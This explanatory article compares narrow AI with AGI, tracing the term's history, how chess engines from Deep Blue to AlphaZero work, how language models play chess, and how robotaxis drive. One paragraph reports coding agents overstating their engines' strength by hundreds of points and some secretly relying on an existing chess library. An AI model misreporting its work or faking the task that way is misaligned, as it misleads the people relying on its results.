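# Narrow AI and artificial general intelligence: how they differ, and whether AGI may never arrive

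## What do "narrow" and "general" mean when said of AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of tasks they can handle. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. A person who learns chess can usually also drive a car, cook a meal, hold a conversation and make a fair attempt at a job they haven't been trained for, such as stopping a leak.

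Researchers call a system like Deep Blue narrow AI, or artificial narrow intelligence (ANI), because it can do only one task or a set of tasks that its builders fixed in advance. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would handle about the same range of cognitive tasks as people, including new ones. Some people think no such system will ever exist, and others think one already does. They disagree partly about what machines can do and partly about what the words mean.

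### Programs, networks and agents

A program is a set of instructions that a computer carries out. For much of AI's history, programmers wrote the rules for doing a task directly into those instructions. A neural network is also a program, but its instructions describe only a lot of repetitive arithmetic. Each unit in the network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and an offset, and applies a simple function f to the sum. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, a unit's output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). The weights w and the offset b are parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network does. A large modern network has many billions of them.

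Nobody types those numbers in. They come from training, which repeats one cycle a great many times. The network produces an output for an example, and a formula scores how wrong the output is. Call that score L. An algorithm, backpropagation, works out how much L would change if each parameter changed slightly, and the training program then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers L:

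w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size, and the procedure is called gradient descent. People choose the examples, the scoring formula and the arrangement of the units, and gradient descent calculates the parameter values.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained first to predict text, one word or part of a word at a time, and then to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT runs on an LLM. An agent is a model that takes a series of actions, with tools or in some environment, to reach a goal. It might search the web, run code and use the result to choose its next step. It depends on a harness, the software around the model that passes it inputs, stores its notes or memory and carries out its actions.

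### From "artificial intelligence" to "AGI"

The founders of AI wanted machines with broad abilities. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten men. They conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Their machines were to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. In the proposal, they promised only a "significant advance" on one or more of these problems over a summer, although Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, write that McCarthy expected to achieve all this within a few months.

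Herbert Simon went further in November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. His address, written with Allen Newell, appeared in print as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Simon said that machines that could think, learn and create already existed. He forecast that in "a visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, takes this passage as an early definition of general intelligence. Simon forecast the range of problems machines would handle, but set no standard for how well they would do on each one.

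Much of the present argument over AGI repeats an earlier dispute about Herbert Simon's vocabulary. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that the mathematician Richard Bellman thought it "irresponsible" to say that machines think, learn and create without carefully defining those words. Simon and Newell replied that the words meant exactly what they mean when people apply them to humans.

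Progress came from work on specific problems. By the end of the 1960s, in Roitblat's account, most researchers had given up trying to solve everything at once and had turned to such problems, later choosing ones with economic value, such as finding cancer in radiological images. Chess programs came to win by searching a tree of possible moves and countermoves, although the writer Douglas Hofstadter had argued in 1979 that winning would require general intelligence. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth four, still predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics.

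Voss and Jovanović think that this turn changed where the intelligence lay as well as which projects researchers chose. A researcher can get good results on one problem by devising a clever solution to it, but the intelligence is then the programmer's. They call this "external" intelligence and contrast it with the "internal" intelligence of a system that can adapt by itself. Their distinction is an early form of the argument that the intelligence in AI systems belongs to the people who make them.

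The philosopher John Searle introduced the terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" in 1980 as part of a separate dispute about computers and minds. Weak AI was the claim that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Strong AI was the claim that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind and understand things. Neither claim is about how many kinds of task a machine can do. A machine that only played chess could count as strong AI in Searle's sense if it really understood chess, and a machine that did every human job would not count if it understood nothing.

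Other writers later used "strong" and "weak" to describe how broad an AI's abilities are. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for machines with broad, human-level abilities and "narrow AI" for the opposite. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel says he disliked this usage because Searle had already given "strong AI" another meaning, and because its natural antonym, "weak", poorly described a chess player like Deep Blue. People still sometimes write "weak AI" when they mean narrow AI.

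The term "artificial general intelligence" has two separate origins. The earlier is *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), in which Gubrud worried that advanced automation would set off an arms race. He defined advanced AGI as systems that match or outdo the human brain "in complexity and speed", can learn general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used wherever industry or the military would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples include managing a mine and planning a battle. He added that such systems need not be "conscious".

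Few people noticed Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book, provisionally titled "Real AI", about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but used it, and he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. Voss and Jovanović give a slightly different account, naming Voss as a third coiner alongside Goertzel and Legg.

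The book that gave AGI its name also defined it. Under its definition, systems must have some self-understanding and self-control, solve varied problems in varied contexts, and be able to learn to handle new problems that they "didn't know about at their time of creation". Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, quotes this definition and points out that it leaves much open, including which problems count. Still, the clause about new problems marks the difference from Deep Blue better than any list of skills could.

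The term AGI also implied a criticism of other AI research. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that it became popular among researchers who felt that projects like Deep Blue had narrowed the field and wanted to return to its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, heard it as "a pejorative" that made everyone else's work look frivolous. She notes that many narrow projects, including game playing, later helped advance machine intelligence. Legg put the term on the front page of DeepMind's first business plan in 2010, and OpenAI made AGI its mission in 2015.

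Many definitions of AGI no longer include physical tasks, so a system could meet them and still be unable to cook. An old test of AGI, often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Robots continued to struggle with doorknobs and laundry, and Mitchell observes that common definitions narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

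### Generality, performance and consciousness

Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle, and performance is how well it does a given task. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, treats the two as independent, using a pocket calculator and the first LLMs as examples. The calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, because it can do nothing else, and making it faster would not widen its range. The first LLMs were weak but general, because they were barely articulate yet would attempt a poem, a summary or a recipe if a user asked.

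In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a grading scheme that makes the same distinction. It sorts systems into narrow and general, then grades each kind by performance, from "Emerging" through "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman". The researchers rated ChatGPT as "emerging AGI", meaning that it roughly matched or slightly outperformed an unskilled person across a wide range of nonphysical tasks. Scientific American criticized the scheme for not specifying how many tasks, or which ones, a system must handle to count as general.

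A single grade also hides how widely a broad system's performance can vary from task to task. A later DeepMind paper, which Kahn describes, calls this a "jagged" profile: current models may beat most people at mathematics and recalling facts but trail average people at learning from experience or understanding social situations.

No person or machine handles every kind of problem. Goertzel concedes that "general" is a problematic word because any real intelligence will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further and denies that general intelligence exists, artificial or natural. She argues that different problems call for different abilities, which can conflict. Young children learn fast and flexibly, but changing so quickly makes them poor long-term planners. Her argument counts against a single all-purpose faculty, but much less against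 a machine whose range is about as wide as a person's, since such a machine could rely on a mixture of abilities, as people apparently do.

Consciousness, or whether a system has any experience, is a separate question. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" either mean superintelligence, a machine far beyond human ability, or are asking whether the machine has a soul. Superintelligence concerns performance, while the question about a soul is part of Searle's dispute. Gubrud set consciousness aside in 1997 because a machine could replace people in a factory or a command post without it.

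### Three definitions and one system

Most current definitions agree that AGI must be broad, but they differ in what they compare it with. Kahn quotes two well-known definitions and reports a view of intelligence from the machine learning researcher François Chollet that works as a third.

| Kind of definition | Wording | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Economic: OpenAI's charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | The work that people get paid for |
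| Cognitive: Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues | Matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" | Ten domains from a psychological model of human intelligence |
| Learning efficiency: Chollet | Intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, whatever it already knows | How quickly it masters an unfamiliar task |

A hypothetical AI agent keeps accounts, writes software and drafts contracts without supervision, better than the office staff it replaces. In this example, such work makes up most of what the economy pays for. But the agent keeps no memory of a job once it is over, and its developers have to train it on thousands of examples before it can take on an unfamiliar kind of task, which a new employee could learn in an afternoon.

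This agent is AGI by OpenAI's wording but not by the cognitive definition, because an educated adult can remember last week, and skill at contracts does not make up for the missing memory. It also does badly on Chollet's view, because its good work shows what it has already learned and very little about how well it learns. If memory was its only gap, adding a dependable long-term memory would make it AGI by Hendrycks and Bengio's definition, but Chollet's objection would still apply. The AI researcher Joscha Bach makes a similar complaint about real systems in Musser's article, where he says that a truly intelligent machine should not have to devour the entire internet.

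Commercial definitions can be odder still. The Information, a technology publication, reported in 2024 that a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, how soon AI could pass his test for AGI by building a technology company worth $1 billion. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang answered. Later in the same conversation he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. The two remarks are consistent under Fridman's test, and they show that a listener can learn little about a machine from the term "AGI" alone.

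### What people mean by "never"

The claim that AGI may never arrive takes several forms, and evidence against one can leave another untouched.

One form of the argument for "never" is that machines rely on their builders for exactly the part of problem solving that makes intelligence general. Roitblat calls the human share "anthropogenic debt". He lists what people contribute to a present-day model, including the training data, the network design, the choice of problems and the prompt, and only one contribution from the machine, the adjustment of parameters by gradient descent. Yet he writes that general intelligence may be achievable, given inventions that nobody has yet made. Concluding "never" from his argument requires a further premise, that no future machine could take over the builders' part. Voss and Jovanović make a related complaint about borrowed intelligence but draw nearly the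 opposite conclusion, that researchers should build a different kind of system.

A stronger claim is that AGI is mathematically impossible. If a proof showed that no computer could do something general intelligence requires, better designs, more data and more money would not help. But the proof would apply only if its assumptions were true of real machines and real people.

Other people accept that AGI is possible but doubt that it will arrive. They may think that it will prove too difficult or expensive to achieve, or that governments or companies will decide against building it. AGI might also arrive without people agreeing that it had, since they already disagree about how to define it. These forecasts are as much about people and institutions as about machines, so proving that AGI is possible would not refute them.

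All of these views conflict with the claim that AGI is already here. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made that claim in a 2023 essay, arguing that the LLMs of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas grants that predicting the next word is a single task, but he thinks it is a special one, because doing it well requires a great deal of knowledge about the world and lets users ask for an open-ended set of things. OpenAI joined them in September 2026, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, although its president, Greg Brockman, also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", as quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

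If breadth alone makes an AI general, then AGI already exists, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue, and the claim that it will never arrive is false. The arguments from dependence and from mathematics apply only under a stricter definition of AGI, which also requires human-level performance across the range of tasks or the ability to take on new problems without the builders' help.

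## How does a chess engine play, and why does its skill not carry over?

Chess programs have been stronger than any human player for about twenty years, but the best of them cannot play draughts, a simpler game on the same board. A chess program, or engine, searches through the moves and countermoves that could follow from a position and scores the positions it reaches. Both the search and the scoring are specific to chess, because people wrote them for the game or training shaped them to it.

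### Minimax and pruning

An engine starts by generating every legal move in the current position. It needs a representation of the board and code for how each piece moves, including special cases such as castling, and it discards any move that would leave its own king in check. It then generates the opponent's replies to each move, its own answers to each reply, and so on, building a tree of positions. The tree grows very fast because a typical middlegame position offers about 35 legal moves. There are about 35⁴, or 1.5 million, ways to play the next four moves, two by each side.

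No engine can follow every branch to the end of the game. It stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number, with positive numbers favouring the engine. The crudest version counts pieces, with a pawn worth 1, a knight 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the much richer formula in Stockfish, an open-source engine that won the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2016:

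v(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₙφₙ(s)

Here s is the position, each φ measures one feature, such as king safety or pawn structure, and each w sets how much that feature counts. People devised the features, and they set the weights partly by hand and partly with automatic tuning.

A formula like this misleads in the middle of an exchange. If the search stops just after the engine's queen captures a defended pawn, it seems to be a pawn ahead, although it is about to lose the queen. Engines therefore keep searching captures until the position is quiet.

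The engine then works backwards from the scores. The opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the engine, so a move is worth only as much as the lowest score among the replies to it. The engine plays the move with the highest such value, a rule called minimax. Suppose it has two moves:

- Move A allows replies worth +3 or −5, so A is worth min(+3, −5) = −5.
- Move B allows replies worth +1 or +2, so B is worth min(+1, +2) = +1.

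The engine plays B, because move A leads to the best outcome in the tree only if the opponent blunders. In a deeper tree, the engine repeats this calculation level by level, taking the highest value on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's.

The engine can often reach the same answer without looking at every position. Suppose it examines B first and finds that B guarantees +1. It then turns to A and first examines the reply worth −5. The opponent can hold A to −5 or less, so A cannot beat B whatever the other reply is worth, and the engine skips the reply worth +3. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the move that minimax would choose.

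The number of positions the engine can skip depends on the order in which it searches moves. If it had started with A, it would have had to examine all four replies. With perfect ordering, the four-move search above examines about 2,450 final positions instead of 1.5 million. Engines therefore first try the moves most likely to be good, using captures and the results of a shallower search as a guide.

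### Deep Blue

Deep Blue searched about 200 million chess positions a second on average. It was a supercomputer with 30 nodes, each containing 16 purpose-built chess chips, and each chip had its own move generator and evaluation function. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, credit the victory over Kasparov to the chips, the parallel design, a complex evaluation function, a database of grandmaster games and "a strong emphasis on search extensions". An extension is a deeper search along a line that seems important, such as a series of checks.

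Deep Blue's chess knowledge came from people. Its designers aimed to put every evaluation term they could find in chess books onto the chip, and they added terms to cover the known weaknesses of computer players. In the opening, Deep Blue first looked up the position in a book of prepared moves. If the position wasn't there, the machine used an extended book based on grandmaster games, which gave moves bonuses or penalties, partly according to how often grandmasters had played them. When a bonus was unusually large, Deep Blue could play the move without searching.

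None of this was useful in other games. The chips could generate only chess moves, and a formula for king safety doesn't apply to Go, which has no king.

### AlphaZero, MuZero and today's Stockfish

DeepMind's AlphaZero used a neural network instead of the handmade formula and the opening book. The network takes in a position and produces two outputs. The first, p, is a probability for each possible move, which serves as a rough first guess at which moves are worth considering. The second, v, is a forecast of the result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win.

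AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, starting from random parameters. For each move it ran 800 simulated continuations, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation went down the tree from the current position, favouring moves that had a high p, had scored well so far and had received few visits. The share of visits that each move ended up with gave a second set of probabilities, π, which was usually better than the network's first guess because it came from looking ahead. At the end of the game the rules gave the actual result, z. Gradient descent then adjusted the network's parameters θ to lower this score:

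l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network forecasts the wrong result. The second is large when the network's first guess differs from what the search found. The third discourages very large parameters. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better targets.

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish at chess after four hours of training. The full run took nine hours and 44 million games, on thousands of Google's specialised chips. AlphaZero then played Stockfish in a 100-game match, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none. It searched only 80 thousand positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, but chose them much better. It also averaged its neural network's scores over a branch, whereas minimax passes a single score up the tree. The researchers suggest that averaging suits a neural network because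 the network's occasional large errors tend to cancel out, while minimax can carry the largest error to the top of the tree.

The team calls this learning "tabula rasa", from a blank slate, but also lists what it supplied. It gave AlphaZero the complete rules, which the program used to simulate moves, recognise the end of a game and score it. The team also set the reward at +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It encoded the board as a stack of grids, with extra grids for information such as castling rights, and matched the network's design to that layout. It used the typical number of legal moves to set the amount of random exploration, and it capped the length of games. It did not program in that a queen is worth more than a knight, or which openings are sound. This complicates the argument that a chess program only displays its programmers' intelligence.

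The same algorithm also learned shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but the team trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play*, a 2026 textbook on games and machine learning, allows that the shared design may contain some element of general learning, but notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The chess network reads 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares and chooses among 4,672 coded moves, while the Go network reads 17 grids of 19 by 19 points and chooses among 362. The chess network therefore cannot take a Go position as input, and its parameters contain nothing about how to surround stones.

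MuZero, a DeepMind system from late 2019, was not given the rules. It learned a model of how the game develops from its own practice and used that model to plan. The blog post *LLMs and path autonomy* notes that it matched AlphaZero's performance. However, it still needed a practice environment that enforced the rules and reported the result.

In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to score positions. They later dropped the handmade formula but kept alpha-beta search. The network runs quickly on an ordinary processor. One move changes only a few squares, so the engine can update the first layer instead of recalculating it for every position.

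### What happens when one rule changes

Suppose a tournament changes the knight's move from two squares and one to the side to three and one. A club player would take a minute to absorb the change and could then start playing, making some bad moves at first but still using most of what they knew about chess. Adapting chess engines to the new rule would require different kinds of work from different people.

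| Design | What must change | Who changes it | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | The move generator in the chips, the evaluation terms that involve knights, the opening books | Chip designers, programmers and grandmasters | No network to retrain, but people must reset the weights |
| Stockfish in 2016 | The move code, the knight's features, the opening book and endgame tables | Programmers | Retuning of the weights |
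| Stockfish today | The move code | Programmers | The network needs games played under the new rule |
| AlphaZero | The rules in the simulator and the meaning of the coded knight moves | Programmers | Yes |
| MuZero | The environment it practises in | Programmers | Yes, because its learned model of the game is now wrong |
| LLM | A sentence in the prompt | The user | None, though it may play badly |

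The move code is easier to update than the old evaluations, because a change to one piece alters what the others are worth, and nobody yet has the experience to say by how much. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, measured this for nine other rule changes, including one that banned castling and one that let pawns also step sideways. They trained AlphaZero from scratch for each variant, with the same settings throughout, and had it play 10,000 fast games against itself. They then fitted a simple formula that predicted the result from the difference in piece counts alone, and used it to estimate each piece's value relative to a pawn.

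None of the nine rule changes altered how the knight moves. Yet a knight was valued at 3.05 pawns in ordinary chess and only 1.8 when pawns could move sideways, because the pawns had become so much stronger. The queen's value fell from 9.5 to 5.92. In that variant, AlphaZero often gave up a knight or bishop for two pawns, and an engine with the traditional values would reject many of those trades. Banning castling hardly changed the knight's value, which was 2.97. How much of an engine needs repair therefore depends on which rule changes, and programmers can't easily tell in advance which changes will require only small repairs.

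The values are approximate. These variants had no established players to test AlphaZero against, so Tomašev and colleagues relied partly on the judgement of Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, who examined the games. Kramnik found some of the patterns in sideways-pawn chess quite "alien". The researchers also had to adjust the rule that ends a game after 50 moves without progress before training began, since players could otherwise shuffle pawns back and forth forever.

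The researchers estimated that about a day of retraining replaced what might have been decades of human play. That is a great advantage over Deep Blue's design. But the network trained for ordinary chess did not adapt to the new game. People defined the new game and ran the training again, which produced a second narrow system.

### How well language models play

If a rule of chess changes, an LLM needs no new code, because a user can describe the change to it. It may still play badly, since LLMs have had a lot of trouble even with ordinary chess.

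Chess ratings estimate strength from results. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated R₁ should score on average

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

points per game against a player rated R₂, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 200 points gives about 76%. The website *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* estimates ratings for LLMs on the scale of Lichess, a free chess server, using engines of fixed strength as reference points. Some of its figures from late 2026 are:

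| Player | Released | Rating | Games | Moves legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium reasoning | November 2026 | 2243 | 13 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | September 2026 | 1996 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high reasoning | November 2026 | 1867 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 118 | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning | April 2026 | 501 | 55 | 96.8% |
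| A program that moves at random | – | 400 | 2,003 | 100% |

The best of these models plays like a strong club player, with an estimated rating of 2132 on the International Chess Federation's scale, where the world's top players are around 2800. Some of the ratings are based on few games, so they are uncertain. Gemini 4 Carbon's 95% interval, for example, runs from 2038 to 2449. Even so, GPT-5.5 plays barely better than random, while a text-completion model from 2023 is rated more than 1,100 points higher. Chess strength evidently does not rise in step with a model's general ability, and it may depend a good deal on how much chess was in the training data.

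But LLMs have improved quickly. *ChessArena* (September 2025) ranked every LLM it tested below Maia-1100, a neural network trained to imitate amateur players. On the late-2026 list, fifteen model settings rate above the stronger Maia-1900. Some of the earlier failures had little to do with chess. In one *ChessArena* setting, the testing software could not read the format of more than half of the answers from OpenAI's o3, and only 1.6% of its answers were illegal moves.

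Unfamiliar positions cause a more revealing kind of failure. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) gave language models 500 positions of each of three kinds, all under the same rules. The first kind had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The second came from playing ten random moves for each side from the starting position, and the third from placing pieces at random on the board.

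With little or no reasoning allowed, Gemini 3 Flash gave illegal moves in 0.2% of the familiar positions, 8.2% of the second kind and 51.6% of the scattered ones. Claude Opus 4.6's rates were 2.2%, 17% and 72%, though these figures include answers with formatting errors. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's design, made no illegal moves. A person who knows how a bishop moves can usually apply that rule in an unfamiliar position, so the result suggests that the models had partly learned which moves go with familiar positions.

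Reasoning helps, but how much is open to interpretation. Pleiss and colleagues measured how much each move worsened the position, in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as 1,000. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's average loss fell from about 846 to 299 in the scattered positions and from about 51 to 12 in familiar ones. The researchers stress that the drop in familiar positions is proportionally larger, and conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. But the absolute drop is much larger in the scattered positions, where memory should help least. Even so, losing an average of about three pawns a move is very poor chess. The models tested are older than the leading models of late 2026, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

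This experiment changed the positions but not the rules. A new knight move would probably be harder, because every recorded game in the training text uses the old one. A model with plenty of time to reason could check each move against the description of the new rule, so it might well play legally. To play well, it would also have to judge the new knight's value, and the training text contains no games played with that knight.

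Training a language model on chess produces strong play. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports a rating of about 2630 for a model trained on chess data using the Llama design, which Meta created for text. Researchers at Princeton took another approach with Queen, released in October 2026. They connected a small language model to a network from Leela Chess Zero so that the language model could read the network's assessment and explain a move in words. Queen's strength at chess comes from the chess network, its narrow component. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), Queen rates 2697 and the chess network alone rates 2987, while the language model without the network rates 514 and lost all 32 of its games.

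### Language models as engine builders

LLMs are much better at writing chess engines than at playing chess. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) asked coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to build engines without chess knowledge or design advice from the researchers. The agents produced 34 engines in 17 programming languages, including COBOL and the typesetting language LaTeX. The strongest engines, all written in mainstream languages such as C and Rust, reached about 2100 Elo. A typical first version in a mainstream language cost between $2 and $30.

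The agents tested their engines without being asked, but they played too few games, at too fast a pace, and overrated the engines by 200 to 1,100 points. A few engines called an existing chess library, so the agent had not really programmed the game. Acher and Jézéquel conclude that people still need to design the strength tests and check for cheating.

The results are far stronger with more human direction. In June 2026 the hobbyist Dylan Hogarth presented an engine whose code Claude had written in about a week. Hogarth designed the approach and ran the training and testing. In *Sable 1.6*, Hogarth (2026) puts the engine at around 3200 on a standard engine rating list. In the same forum thread, the veteran chess programmer Ed Schröder joked that handmade evaluation had died in about 2020 and "HWC", presumably hand-written code, in 2026.

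If the knight's move changed, an agent that can write a whole engine could presumably edit the move code in an existing one and start the retraining, which the table assigns to programmers. Agents have already done something close to this for a simpler game. In 2026, coding agents had three hours to build an AlphaZero-style training system for Connect Four, and the programs from Claude Opus 4.7 won as first player against a strong solver in seven of eight trials. The resulting program is still narrow, though the agent that builds it is not limited to one game.

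### Why chess did not need general intelligence

Chess is a well-structured problem, with a defined starting state, a set of allowed moves and a clear test of success. Deep Blue's builders could exploit this structure with fast search, and AlphaZero's could have it play 44 million games and get the correct result of each one. In 1979, Douglas Hofstadter reasonably expected championship chess to require general intelligence, because the only strong players anyone could study were people, who were intelligent in other ways too. A person uses memory, planning and imagination in chess, and uses the same abilities in a job or a quarrel. The engines play better than people do, but their methods don't require such broad abilities.

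AlphaZero's algorithm worked for three games with few changes, so it is more general than any of the systems it produced. But it worked because people had already turned each game into rules, a board encoding and a score. The method has nothing to practise on if nobody can write down the allowed moves or say exactly what counts as winning.

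## Is a self-driving car a narrow system?

Driving is one task, as chess is, but nobody can list all the situations it includes. A driver may meet a mattress in the road, a police officer waving traffic through a red light, or a child running after a dog. The goal is also vaguer than checkmate. A good drive is safe, legal and reasonably quick, and doesn't hold up other people. Sometimes a driver can't do all of that at once.

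A robotaxi, which carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, has to cope with this using software its developers finished before the trip. It is therefore harder to classify as narrow or general than a chess engine.

### Moravec's paradox

Deep Blue could not move its own chess pieces, so one of its builders sat across from Kasparov and moved them, a task a small child could have done. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox.

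Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them so good at both that people don't notice the work involved. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard because they aren't especially good at it. On this view, how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine.

The history of self-driving cars fits the pattern. Google began its self-driving project, now the separate company Waymo, in 2009, twelve years after Deep Blue's win, and the public could not ride in its driverless cars until 2020. But the paradox is a generalisation from experience, and driving is now a partial exception. Robotaxis crash less often than human drivers in the places they serve. Their remaining problems often arise after they have detected an object correctly, when they have to work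 out how to respond to an unusual scene.

### How a robotaxi drives

A robotaxi's software runs through the same cycle several times a second. It begins with the sensors. Waymo's cars use cameras, radar and lidar, which fires laser pulses and times their reflections. If a pulse returns after t seconds and c is the speed of light, the object is at a distance of

d = ct / 2

so a pulse that returns after 400 billionths of a second has hit something 60 metres away. Neural networks combine the readings and label what is there, such as a cyclist or a traffic cone, with an estimate of its position and speed.

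The software also has to locate the car. Satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, enough to place the car in the wrong lane, so Waymo's software matches sensor readings to a detailed map the company made in advance. The map also records lanes, kerbs and traffic lights. Roadworks can make the map wrong overnight, and the software then has to rely on what the sensors detect.

Next, the software predicts what everyone else will do. It usually produces several possible futures, each with a probability, and then looks for a path that works out well across them. In a simplified form, the planner chooses the path with the lowest expected cost:

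expected cost = p₁C₁ + p₂C₂ + … + pₙCₙ

Here each p is the probability of one future, and each C is how bad the path would be in that future. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb has a 5% chance of stepping out. If the car keeps the same speed, C is 0 if the pedestrian stays put and 100 if not, so the expected value of C is 5. If the car slows down, C is 1 either way because of the lost time, so the car slows down. A planner that used a chess engine's minimax rule would prepare only for the worst thing other road users could do, so it would never set off, because another driver could always swerve into the car.

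If the software still can't resolve a situation, it can send a question to a person. SAE International, an engineering body, calls this remote assistance, which it defines as information or advice that a human elsewhere gives to a car in driverless operation. The assistant might confirm that a junction is clear or suggest a route around an obstacle, while the car's own software steers and brakes. Assistants also help after crashes. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, a remote agent called 911 after a Waymo car braked but still hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The agent later gave the car directions to the kerb.

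### Levels of automation

SAE sorts driving systems into six levels, according to how much of the driving they do and under what conditions.

| Level | What the system does | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment |
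| 3 | Does all the driving in set conditions | Sit in the driver's seat and take over when the system requests it |
| 4 | Does all the driving in set conditions and stops safely if it can't continue | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could drive | Nothing |

The set conditions, called the car's operational design domain, are the roads, places, weather and other circumstances in which its makers designed it to drive itself. A domain might cover certain districts of a city in any weather except snow. Waymo's cars are Level 4. Level 5 cars do not yet exist, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

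Level 5 differs from Level 4 in generality, meaning the range of places and conditions a car can handle, rather than in how well the car drives. A car that was safer than every human driver in Phoenix would remain at Level 4 if it could not drive in a Norwegian winter, and a Level 5 car could be a mediocre driver everywhere. François Chollet uses Level 5 driving as an example of what he calls "broad generalisation". SAE does not expect even a Level 5 car to drive through a blizzard that would stop any human driver.

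### How well robotaxis drive in late 2026

Waymo's service reached 14 US cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). State data show that it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month, or about 357,000 a week, and that nearly half the miles had no passenger on board (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The company extends its domain piece by piece, and in late October it added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

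By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about a third of them in Phoenix. On its safety data page, Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
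| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

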